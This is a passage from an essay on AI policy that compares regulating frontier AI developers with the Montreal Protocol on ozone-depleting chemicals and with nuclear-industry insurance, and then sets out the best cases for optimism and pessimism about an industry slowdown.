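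*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the treaty's success to scientific agreement about the danger, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries. AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisations and puts competitors under more immediate pressure. In a discussion that Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", because a few factories made the chemicals and substitutes were easy to find. Another replied that a handful of companies in one country build the most advanced AI. The second participant is right that development is concentrated, but overlooks Chinese developers and the lack of a substitute. The first understates how much work the substitutes needed after the treaty.

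Other writers compare frontier AI to nuclear power instead. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct industrial parallel, because both industries risk accidents too large for ordinary compensation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could ruin the whole industry, as nuclear operators feared after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Developers therefore have a reason to police one another, but each can skimp on safety and leave the others to bear most of the consequences. The paper proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer enforcing safety standards.

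American nuclear operators had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most were utilities with local monopolies, so they could shut down a plant for repairs without losing customers to a less careful competitor. They also had a regulator that could close their plants.

### The best cases for optimism and pessimism

The optimistic case depends more on law than imitation. A few American companies lead the field, and one government can regulate all of them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September call to slow down, so the industry is less united against limits than CFC producers were before DuPont began supporting them in 1986. Accidents have already embarrassed several companies, and a more sympathetic Congress takes office in January. Evaluators are learning to work inside companies before any law requires it.

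A law could also help create the missing substitute. Dugoua found that the Montreal Protocol led to many more patents on CFC replacements. If companies had to show that more powerful models were safe before selling them, they would have a much stronger reason to work out how to make them safe. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules were promising, while AI researchers have no comparable list of designs that they know would make a very powerful model safe.

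The pessimistic case is that AI companies will adopt the easy forms of restraint, such as publishing reports and filtering dangerous requests, but not the costly one, which is slowing development. Oil companies similarly accepted climate science and kept expanding production. Models are also the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither can give them up as DuPont gave up CFCs.

Time may be the greatest difference between frontier AI and the historical cases. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and the Montreal Protocol, and another nine before most CFC production was due to end in industrialised countries. AI development already moves much faster than that, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it is speeding up. The case for pessimism about a slowdown is stronger unless governments act much faster than they did on ozone.
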